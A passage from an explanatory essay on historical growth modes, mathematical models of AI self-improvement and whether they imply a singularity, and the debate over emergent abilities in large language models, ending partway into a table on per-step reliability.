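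To predict the next mode, Hanson assumed that its doubling time would shrink by about as much as in earlier transitions. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, divided by 144 (the ratio of farming's doubling time to industry's), gives about 2.3 weeks. The other ratios give 1.3 and 2.1 weeks, one of them from a comparison with the growth of animal brains before humans. In his illustration, the new mode would first become noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

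The agreement between these figures is misleading. The added version fits the past almost as well, but gives doubling times from about three weeks to four years. Hanson's results also changed as he revised the work. In June 1998, he announced a doubling time of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, while the abstract of a later version refers to days.

The timing is even less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of world output as foraging or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson found that, with data only up to 1900, his preferred version would have put the changeover to industry in 2060 instead of 2020, and he concluded that his date estimates were less reliable than his growth rate estimates.

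Growth has also fallen short of the forecast. The forecast of a doubling time in weeks starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12% a year. The world economy has never sustained that rate and has not been approaching it. Hanson's formula treats the present as the middle of a slow transition and implies growth of about 5.7% a year by 2020. According to Roodman's figures below, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year.

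### Erdil's phase transitions

Ege Erdil applied Hanson's modes to AI in a 2022 essay for the forecasting site Metaculus. He calls the changes between modes phase transitions and defines transformative AI as a development in AI that triggers one. He rounds the doubling times to 100,000, 1,000 and 10 years, and estimates that the first transition took about 1,000 years and the second about 200.

Both transitions took less time than a single doubling in the old phase, so Erdil expects little warning of the next. He thinks signs would appear less than half a doubling ahead, or under ten years at the present pace. But the first transition took only about 1% of the old doubling time, while the second took about 20%. At those percentages, a transition in an economy that doubles every 20 years would take between about ten weeks and four years.

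Erdil then asks how long the industrial phase is likely to last. Foraging lasted about 8.9 doublings of output, farming lasted about 7.5, and industry has already lasted about 10. He assumes that a phase is equally likely to end in any doubling, but that nobody knows how likely. Under his assumptions, the chance that the industrial phase continues for at least *x* more doublings is

(26.4 ÷ (26.4 + *x*))²

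where 26.4 is the sum of the three numbers. This gives a 14% chance of a transition within two doublings, which is Erdil's figure, and a 29% chance within five, or roughly a century. The chance reaches 50% after about eleven doublings. Erdil quotes a median of about seven, which comes from a simpler calculation that fixes the chance at 10% per doubling.

Erdil uses these odds as a starting point for judging the evidence about AI. Moving from 14% to even odds would take evidence about six times as likely to appear if a transition is coming within two doublings as if it isn't. He thought the evidence in 2022 fell far short of this. His method keeps the historical estimate separate from the evidence about AI, so anyone can reassess that evidence as AI changes.

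If a transition comes within about a century, he puts the chance that AI causes it at 65%, because AI research is the only field he can see that is growing fast and could plausibly take over the whole economy. He doesn't go higher because industry was not growing unusually fast in 1400, and nobody then could have picked it out as the next growth mode.

### The doomsday equation

The rival reading uses a single equation for the whole of history:

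growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here y is the size of the population or economy, and s and B are constants. Growth is exponential if B is 0, but if B is above 0 it is singular, meaning that y reaches infinity at a fixed date.

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this equation to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They reasoned that animals mostly compete as their numbers grow, while people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. With t as the date in years, their result was

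population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator in von Foerster's population formula reaches zero on Friday, 13 November 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that he did not believe this would happen. He wanted to draw attention to population growth, and his paper recommends controlling it by reducing family size.

The table compares the equation's values for the middle of each year with approximate estimates of the actual population.

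| Year | Equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion |

For three decades after 1960, world population was higher than the equation predicted. It was still higher in 1994, according to the mathematician Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Growth had therefore been slowing for a generation before population fell below the prediction. By 2020, the equation predicted growth of about 15% a year, while actual growth was about 1%.

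The equation failed because greater wealth stopped leading people to have more children. Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. One leading explanation is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Food shortages had little to do with the decline, and the equation had no term for what people would want once they were richer.

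### Why growth might accelerate

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of why population growth had accelerated. He assumed that more people produce more ideas, and that before modern times better technology mainly fed a larger population instead of making each person richer. A larger population then finds improvements faster, which support a still larger population. Using figures from a million years ago to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, so a doubling of the population more than doubled its growth rate.

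Kremer also tested the theory without fitting a curve. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off Australia, Tasmania and the Americas from the larger population of Eurasia and Africa. The theory predicts that places with more people would develop technology faster, and broadly they did. This is better evidence for a mechanism than the curve, though there are only a few such places and they differed in many ways besides population. Population also can't explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain and not in China, which had far more people.

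Ideas have this effect because everyone can use the same idea at once. David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, illustrates this with an economy that begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the workers and factories doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, enough to triple all its inputs in the next generation, and output rises ninefold to 36. Growth would not accelerate this way if technology stayed the same.

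### Roodman's 2047

Roodman (2020) built the most careful version of the single curve in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, using world output instead of population. His preferred series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people at $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He added a constant for wear and loss to the equation above, and a random shock at every moment, so a plague or an early invention can affect growth for centuries, as in reality. He borrowed the mathematics from financial economists' models for pricing options.

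Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The fitted model makes infinite output practically certain, although he had hoped that adding randomness would make it merely possible. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Fitting the model to different data changes the date.

| Data | Median date of infinite output or population |
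|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| De Long's estimates of world output, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 2022 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

One of these dates has already passed. Roodman does not treat any of them as a forecast, because physics rules out infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests. When he extended a related model to include natural resources that growth depletes, output soared and then collapsed.

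He also tested whether the Industrial Revolution could be an ordinary fluctuation around a single curve. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible histories from then to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. In similar tests, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, and since 1990 output has been lower than the model predicts. So the curve describes the long acceleration well but misses the two developments that matter most for a phase transition, the surge of the nineteenth century and the steady growth of recent decades. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, all of which may be over.

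Hanson had compared the two readings. A hyperbola fitted to his data reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, against 1.7% for his three blended curves. This is weaker evidence for the phases than it seems. His blend has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three, so the blend would probably fit better even if both were wrong. Christiano made a similar objection in the discussion of Garfinkel's review, arguing that a theory with more adjustable parts should start with a lower probability.

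### How good are the numbers?

Much of the evidence about past growth is educated guesswork. Hanson and Roodman both relied on population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." To allow for errors, Roodman used a database that gives margins of uncertainty of 25% either way for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. The highest plausible figure for the year 1 is therefore seven times the lowest.

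The oldest figures are less reliable. Hanson's foraging phase depends heavily on an estimate that half a million people were alive roughly 750,000 years ago. Roodman checked the source, a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, and found that multiplying its figures for area and population density gives 9.65 million. When Roodman asked about this, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. If the larger figure were right, more people would have been alive then than in 10,000 BCE, and all the growth of the foraging phase would have come in its first 1.25 million years or so, with no net growth after that.

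No one measured economic output in ancient times, so De Long inferred incomes from population growth, using a relationship he found in data from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Roodman assumed that everyone lived at subsistence level in 10,000 BCE and that income rose with population in the gaps between later estimates. Estimates of world output before about 1800 therefore mostly reflect population.

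Ben Garfinkel's 2020 review of the evidence, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, focused on these problems. He tested and rejected the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output until the twentieth century. He also argued that Kremer's main statistical result showed only that population growth had sped up, which was already well known. He thought the most likely alternative to a hyperbola was that growth before modern times was "a hard-to-characterize mess", with some rough upper limit on its speed. He cited radiocarbon studies suggesting that farming brought distinct accelerations in several regions, which is hard to reconcile with a single smooth curve.

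Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Growth proportional to output means that B is 1, but any B above 0 leads to infinity, including Roodman's own 0.55. He also defended Kremer, who had checked whether the errors in his model looked random, as they should if the model is right. He largely agreed with Garfinkel about the data, and doubted that elaborate mathematics was clearly better than verbal argument when the figures were so bad.

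Some conclusions are more sensitive to bad data than others. When Roodman shifted all his figures up or down, with the largest shifts for the oldest, the median date moved only between 2043 and 2050. Nobody seriously doubts that growth is much faster now than it was ten thousand years ago. But the figures can't reliably show whether growth sped up in steps or along a smooth curve, which would decide whether history contains phase transitions.

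### From people to machines

Even with perfect data, two transitions would be a very small sample. Erdil's calculation accounts for this, which is why it gives such a wide range of dates. The sample also may not be relevant, because both transitions happened in economies where people did all the thinking, and people took about 20 years to raise and train.

The growth modes also fail to explain what starts a new mode. Hanson suggests that a mode may begin only once the economy reaches a certain size or density. He also notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, and that the whole economy reached that pace only much later, so networks of specialists may have driven the industrial mode. Both ideas are plausible, but neither specifies what size or which network would start the next mode.

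Hanson's account suggests looking for a small part of the economy that keeps growing much faster than the rest. In the discussion of Garfinkel's review, Christiano gave the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two. It would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points a year or two later. But Hanson points out that most fast-growing sectors slow down before they get that large, so rapid growth in the AI industry is not enough to show that a new mode has begun.

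The accelerating curve is more useful for thinking about AI because its mechanism is clearer. For most of history, more output supported more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output further. Tom Davidson argues in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that falling birth rates broke this loop in the late nineteenth century, because extra output no longer produced extra workers. Capital and technology could still build on each other, but not enough to keep growth accelerating. This would explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth since.

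If AI could do the work that people do, including research, the loop could start again. Output would pay for more computers, which would act as more workers and find more ideas, and a new worker would take as long to make as a computer does. This argument depends on machines being able to replace people across most of the economy, and on there being enough new ideas for them to find. Estimates of the population in 10,000 BCE have no bearing on either condition, and the argument doesn't depend on past jumps in growth or on Roodman's date.

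## When does a loop of self-improvement run away?

A loop in which AI improves AI could speed up, keep a steady pace or die away, depending on how much each gain in ability adds to the rate of further gains. The simplest model is a single equation:

rate of change of A = k × A^p

A is ability on some scale, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the power that determines how the system behaves. If p is 0, ability has no effect on the rate, so growth is linear. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate, and growth is exponential. If p is 2, doubling A quadruples the rate. The doomsday equation for world population has the same form, with p equal to B + 1, so Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B corresponds to a p of 1.55.

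In the table below, A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so growth begins at 10% a year in every row.

| p | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | About 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | No value |
| 2 | 2 | No value | No value | No value | No value |

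The rows for p = 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are hard to tell apart for the first ten years but differ widely after a hundred. With p at 1.1, the first doubling takes 6.7 years and each later one takes 93% as long as the one before. The lengths of these infinitely many doublings add up to exactly 100 years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. With p at 0.9, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so the total time grows without limit.

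When A starts at 1, it becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (k × (p − 1)) years. If p is 1.01, this takes a thousand years. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked through the same cases and was surprised that a power of only 2 was enough for a singularity. He then found that any power above 1 would do. As p falls towards 1, the singularity moves further into the future but still occurs.

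### Where the power comes from

The equation is no use for prediction without some reason to expect one value of p over another. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make only 1.4 times as much progress. β (beta) is above 0 and accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve only half the yearly percentage improvement once a technology is four times as good.

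With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones argued that technology had grown exponentially because the population producing the ideas had also grown exponentially.

AI makes a difference because improving the technology also increases the number of researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, and let A be its efficiency, meaning how much research labour it gets out of a unit of computing. With an amount of computing C, the labour is L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

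rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C is constant, p is 1 + λ − β, and growth is singular when λ is greater than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the labour, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling leaves the growth rate 15% higher, whereas with the two values swapped it leaves the rate 13% lower.

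Ord uses r for the power p, while Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their work on automated AI research, use it for the ratio λ/β. Below, r always means the ratio. Because p = 1 + β × (r − 1), both numbers pass 1 at the same point, so r determines whether the loop runs away. It doesn't determine how soon on its own, because p also depends on β. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is 2 and p is 1.1. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is still 2 but p is 1.5. Starting from growth of 10% a year, the first case reaches infinity in 100 years and the second in 20.

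This model could understate the potential for runaway growth in two ways. First, Ord points out that it describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because A measures only how efficiently AI does work of a given quality. An AI could also use its research to become more intelligent. Second, the model holds computing constant. Sandberg describes a growth model in which research uses both capital and labour, and reinvested output adds to the capital. In that model, capital and past discoveries can together produce singular growth with a fixed population, even when neither could do so alone. The fixed-computing model could also overstate the potential for runaway growth, because it assumes that AI does all the research and that every gain takes effect at once.

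### Solomonoff's infinity point

In 1985, Solomonoff had treated computers as researchers in the same way to estimate how long the last of his milestones would take. He assumed that each year's spending on machines adds to the community of computer scientists, and that the price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the community's size. The community's growth then depends on the square of its size, which corresponds to a p of 2, so the community becomes infinitely large at a finite date.

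Spending affects that date less than one might expect. By Solomonoff's figures, the infinity comes after 4.6 years if a year's budget could buy machines equal to the entire human community at the starting price. With a tenth of that budget it comes after 11.1 years, and with a hundredth after 21.5, which is less than five times the original wait.

Most of the growth comes at the end. With the middle budget, Solomonoff's equation puts the community at ten times its original size about fourteen months before the infinity, a hundred times about six weeks before, and a thousand times about four days before. He knew that such infinities usually mean an equation has stopped being valid, and he claimed only a hundredfold increase. But even this requires a community already ten times its original size to grow another tenfold in about a year, while somebody designs and manufactures several new generations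 of chips.

Ord simplifies the model to the series Yudkowsky used in the 1990s. In that series, computing speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Solomonoff assumed that each improvement multiplies the speed of computers. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started with a similar assumption, then tried to weaken it. In his first version, every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computing power. While people add knowledge at a steady pace, computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Once computers add knowledge in proportion to their power, the result is a singularity, whether or not people keep working alongside them.

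Moravec decided that this was "surely too optimistic". Discoveries often replace each other instead of multiplying each other's effects, and searching through more knowledge may take more computing. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. But he found that a singularity still occurs if computing power rises with the square of knowledge, as it would if better knowledge increased both the power of each computer and the number of computers.

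Hal Finney objected that same year to the step from computing power back to knowledge, whereas Moravec had weakened only the step from knowledge to computing power. Finney thought the growth of knowledge could not stay proportional to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating so many computers would waste some of that power. These two reasons are much the same as the ones behind β and λ.

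In 2003, Moravec looked for an equation that would give slightly faster than exponential growth without reaching infinity in finite time, and found one by making the rate of change A × (1 + log A). Growth is then doubly exponential, which roughly means that the number of zeros in A grows exponentially. If the zeros doubled every ten years, 10 would become 100 after ten years, 10,000 after twenty, 100 million after thirty and 10^16 after forty. A still has a finite value on every date, but squaring the logarithm in the equation would bring back the singularity.

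According to Ord, Kurzweil also preferred an equation of the form A log A, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. One plausible mechanism is that AI researchers exchange ideas, so each becomes slightly more productive as their number, A, grows. Their total output could then rise as A log A.

Kurzweil thought that history already showed doubly exponential growth. In *celebrating* (2020), a set of essays reissued for the fifteenth anniversary of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes that the price-performance of computing took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years around 1950, and about one year "now", meaning around 2001, when he first made the argument. These figures fit a singular curve better than a doubly exponential one. In doubly exponential growth, the doubling time eventually falls by a constant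 percentage per decade. Under the simple equation with p above 1, it falls by a constant number of years. Kurzweil's doubling time falls by one year every half-century, which would take it to zero around 2050. Three rounded figures are far too few to settle which curve is right, but they don't support doubly exponential growth.

Ord gives a general test for telling the two kinds of growth apart. The time A needs to climb one small step is the size of the step divided by the rate of change at that height. There is a singularity exactly when these times, added up from the starting point to infinity, give a finite total. For A log A the total is infinite. Equations like this occupy only a narrow band between exponential and singular growth, and even slight duplication of work or exhaustion of ideas could push a system out of it. Ord would have regarded such equations as little more than a footnote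 if the rounds of improvement took no time.

### Rounds take time

Equations of this kind assume that ability feeds back into research continuously, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, the time the sound takes to travel. The steps in AI research are much longer. A company may need months to train a model before it can help build the next one, and new machinery for making chips can take decades to develop.

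Whether ability becomes infinite in a finite time can depend on whether it grows continuously or in steps. Suppose ability starts at 2 and grows each year by the square of its value. If the growth is continuous, ability reaches infinity after six months. If each gain takes effect only at the end of a year, ability goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million, and reaches about 10 trillion after five years. It never becomes infinite, because there are only finitely many steps before any date and each one adds a finite amount. If the steps have a fixed length, this is true for any rule about how much each step adds.

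The only way to get a singularity is for the rounds themselves to get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term that biologists and nuclear physicists use in the same way. His theorem is that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps.
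- The gains from all the rounds, added together, grow without limit.

If the generation times have an infinite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so ability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a limit, ability never passes it. But if the times have a finite total and the gains have no limit, every round finishes before some fixed date, and ability passes every finite level before then.

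Moravec's results look different when expressed in rounds. Suppose the first round takes two years, and the machines of the nth round work n times as fast as the first ones. The hundredth round ends after about 10 years and the millionth after about 29, and the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If they work n² times as fast instead, infinitely many rounds fit into about 3.3 years. For a singularity, speed doesn't have to double each round, as it does in Solomonoff's model, but it has to rise somewhat faster than in proportion to the number of rounds.

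The size of the gains hardly matters to the theorem, provided that their total has no limit. They can even shrink with every round. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases, of which only the second has a singularity. In the first, the generation time falls as 1/n and every round multiplies ability by 2 to the power of its current value. In the second, the generation time falls very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, but the nth round adds only 1/n to ability.

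Whether ability ever reaches infinity can matter little in practice. If ability starts at 1 and the first round takes a year, then after just over two years ability has 620 digits in the first case and is about 3 in the second. The second case reaches infinity after about 100.6 years, but seven months before that, ability is still only about 500. Over the next decade, the first system is therefore far more worrying, even though it never has a singularity. Ord's theorem shows what an infinity requires, but how much each round adds still matters greatly to the people living through it.

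A laboratory would also probably start new rounds of improvement before finishing earlier ones. With many projects running at once, improvements would arrive almost continuously, but each would still depend on the tools available when work on it began. Ord shows that an equation with this kind of delay behaves like the stepwise equation rather than the continuous ones. If the delay is fixed, growth can be faster than exponential but never singular.

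### A floor of one month

The length of a round almost certainly can't fall to zero, so the table shows what happens when it stops falling. It adds a minimum round length to the simple version of Solomonoff's model, in which each round doubles ability and takes half as long as the last.

| Time since the start | No minimum | Minimum of one month | Minimum of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
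| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 years | No value | 64 | 8 |
| 5 years | No value | About 262,000 | 16 |
| 6 years | No value | About 1.1 billion | 32 |

With a minimum of one month per round, the first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would take three weeks without the minimum, so it and every later round take a month. From then on ability grows exponentially, doubling every month, or by a factor of 4,096 a year. With a minimum of a year, growth settles at one doubling a year, only twice as fast as at the start. Neither case has a singularity, but they differ far more than the first two columns do over most of the first four years.

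The minimum time depends on which part of AI development is in the loop. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, to months for a better way of training models, to seconds for the scaffold, the software that supplies a model with instructions and tools. The scaffold is only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An AI that repeatedly redesigned its own scaffold would probably find some improvements and then run out, because the model inside would stay the same. The shortest loops are therefore likely to stall early, and the longer ones to set the pace of improvement.

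Doubling times can be misleading here. A round that takes a month and quadruples ability has the same doubling time as one that takes two weeks and doubles it. If the gain per round kept rising but every round still took a month, the doubling time would fall towards zero. A chart of it would seem to be heading for a singularity, even though one can't happen while each round takes a month.

### From one exponential to another

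An intelligence explosion might go through several phases if the rounds of self-improvement have a minimum length and each one improves AI by a constant percentage, conditions Ord finds quite plausible. At first, people do the research and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, ability grows exponentially again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, ability levels off as it approaches a limit.

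This is close to what a phase transition would require, though it contains no mathematical singularity. Growth shifts from one regime to another, much as it does between Hanson's growth modes. Whether the shift is abrupt depends on how quickly the generation time falls, which the phases do not specify. The constant percentage gain is also only an assumption. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, the gains will shrink, and shorter rounds may only offset this.

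An intelligence explosion could reach its limit at any of several levels. Even perfect reasoning has limits, since it cannot replace experiments or reliably predict chaotic systems. Available resources set a lower limit, because the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. Silicon chips and neural networks could set a still lower one, since they may be far from the best possible hardware and software. Training data may also lack information that nobody has written down. Or the process could stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Nothing in the equations implies that an explosion would end near perfect rationality, though discussions of superintelligence often assume it would.

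A limit might be hard to detect in advance. In the standard equation for growth that levels off, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit the system has used up. At 1% of the limit, the rate has fallen by only a hundredth of its initial value, and at 10% by only a tenth, so early data would fit exponential growth almost perfectly. If ability initially doubled every month, it would go from 10% of the limit to 90% in a little over six months.

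Growth that never becomes infinite can also change abruptly for other reasons. Sandberg describes a 1979 model by Rein Taagepera that links population, technology and non-renewable resources. Growth in this model doesn't reach a singularity, but it can switch from one kind to another, possibly very quickly. Which switch comes first depends on whether resources run out before people learn to recycle them.

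### Infinities that do no harm

Nobody knows how to measure intelligence with a single number, and the shape of the growth curve depends on the measure chosen as well as on the machine. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly (p = 0) in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But an Elo rating is a logarithm of the player's odds of beating a given opponent, so measured by those odds, the same programs have improved roughly exponentially (p = 1).

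Ord points out that singular growth is less sensitive to this choice. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. People can therefore disagree about whether AI progress is faster than exponential and still agree about whether it is heading for a singularity.

This fails when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right makes a mistake about once every 100 tasks, and at 99.9% it makes one about every 1,000. If it reached 100%, the average number of tasks between mistakes would be infinite. That would be a real infinity on a sensible engineering measure, but it would mean only that the system had stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord compares this infinity with one in the first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, which appeared at the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish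 that it came from the coordinates and not from anything happening there.

The same could happen with the time horizon, a popular measure from the testing organisation METR. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. If the time horizon were infinite, no task of the kinds METR uses would be too long for the system. But the system might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas, and other systems might do the same tasks with far less computing.

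Efficiency, the quantity in the Jones equation, could have this problem too. Much recent progress comes from training AI on problems where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Ord doubts that current methods would work as well on problems without such a check, even with unlimited computing. An explosion in efficiency could therefore reach its limit and still leave AI worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

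### Can anyone tell in advance?

A growth rate can keep rising without producing a singularity. Suppose the growth rate of some measure of AI rises steadily from zero, reaching 10% a month after one month, 20% after two and 30% after three. If it keeps rising at that pace, with continuous compounding, the measure grows about 1,300-fold in a year and three-trillion-fold in two, but it never becomes infinite. A singularity depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has seen. A p above 1 over the range researchers have measured is some evidence for a runaway, but the gains could fall off just beyond that range, or the rounds could stop getting shorter.

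*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) aims to replace speculation about a singularity with tests on data that companies already collect. Its central test estimates p from records of how quickly a system's ability improves at each level of ability. If p stays above 1, the test gives a latest date by which ability would become infinite. If p stays at 1 or below and the multiplier in front has a limit, the test rules that out. The serious difficulty is that both conclusions depend on how p behaves at levels of ability that AI has yet to reach, and no record covers those levels.

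Jafari and colleagues propose a scale that measures ability by how far a system's errors have fallen towards the lowest level possible for each task. If those lowest levels are real, the scale has a maximum, so ability measured on it can never go to infinity. The estimate of p also depends on where the scale's zero is set. For example, a quantity that grows exponentially from 1 has a p of 1, but adding 100 to every reading raises the estimate at the start to about 101. They treat such shifts as harmless. A shift doesn't affect whether the quantity goes to infinity, but it does change the estimate of p, which is the number they propose to monitor.

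Jafari and colleagues' treatment of physical limits is more promising. A data centre has a fixed supply of power, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the data centre can do only a limited number of calculations per second. Memory and communication links impose further limits. Jafari and colleagues turn these limits into caps on the rate of improvement, and treat power caps and compulsory tests as ways for people to impose lower ones. However, a power limit rules out a runaway only if there is also a limit on how much one calculation can achieve. In the Jones equation, computing was constant and growth was still singular whenever λ was greater than β, because each calculation achieved more and more.

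Generation times are easier to measure than p or the ultimate limits of computing. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report generation times, especially for the two longest stages of building a model (initial training on large amounts of data and later training on problems with checkable answers). He also warns against treating the absence of a singularity as reassuring. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

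## Do AI abilities appear suddenly at a threshold?

The growth equations model feedback, but AI could also become much more powerful without improving itself, by crossing a capability threshold. In 2022, large language models, which learn by predicting text, seemed to gain abilities suddenly at such thresholds.

### Abilities that appear with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities from earlier experiments. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Typically, scores stay near chance while models grow enormously, then climb well above it. Wei and colleagues compared this with a phase transition.

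The table gives some of the sizes at which abilities appeared, in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

| Ability | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Using a "scratchpad" to add eight-digit numbers | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Two- and three-digit arithmetic | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Two- and three-digit arithmetic | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Exam questions in 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
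| Exam questions in 26 subjects | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

LaMDA models had to be about five times as large as GPT-3 models before they could do the same arithmetic. Chinchilla passed its exam threshold at a quarter of Gopher's size, though the two took similar computing power to train. Size is therefore only a rough substitute for whatever quantity is critical. Wei and colleagues made the same point, and expected that better training data could make abilities appear in smaller models.

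### The model or the metric

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the sudden jumps in ability mostly came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right is p, and the errors are independent, its chance of a correct answer is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.9, the chance of a correct answer rises from 1% to 59%, with most of the increase near the end.

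"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are marked, using two arithmetic tasks and the GPT-3 family. Under all-or-nothing marking, accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the same answers were marked by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance under all-or-nothing marking. Earlier tests had been too short to detect this, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time.

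Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the original examples. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring methods. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared under a score based on the probability the model gave the right answer. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

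Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They found that on six of their tasks, models still scoring near chance were already giving more probability to the right answers. But they thought all-or-nothing marking could at best partly explain the jumps, because it doesn't account for improvement in the intermediate steps of a calculation, and because multiple-choice tests showed jumps too. The LaMDA result is a good reply to the point about multiple-choice tests, but it doesn't show that every ability improves smoothly, since Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore only models whose outputs they could get.

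### A task with a hundred steps

Even if every jump came from all-or-nothing marking, some would still matter, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A computer program with one wrong line may not run. The table shows the chance that an AI completes a task without error, assuming that its mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the result.

| Reliability per step | Average errors in 100 steps | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
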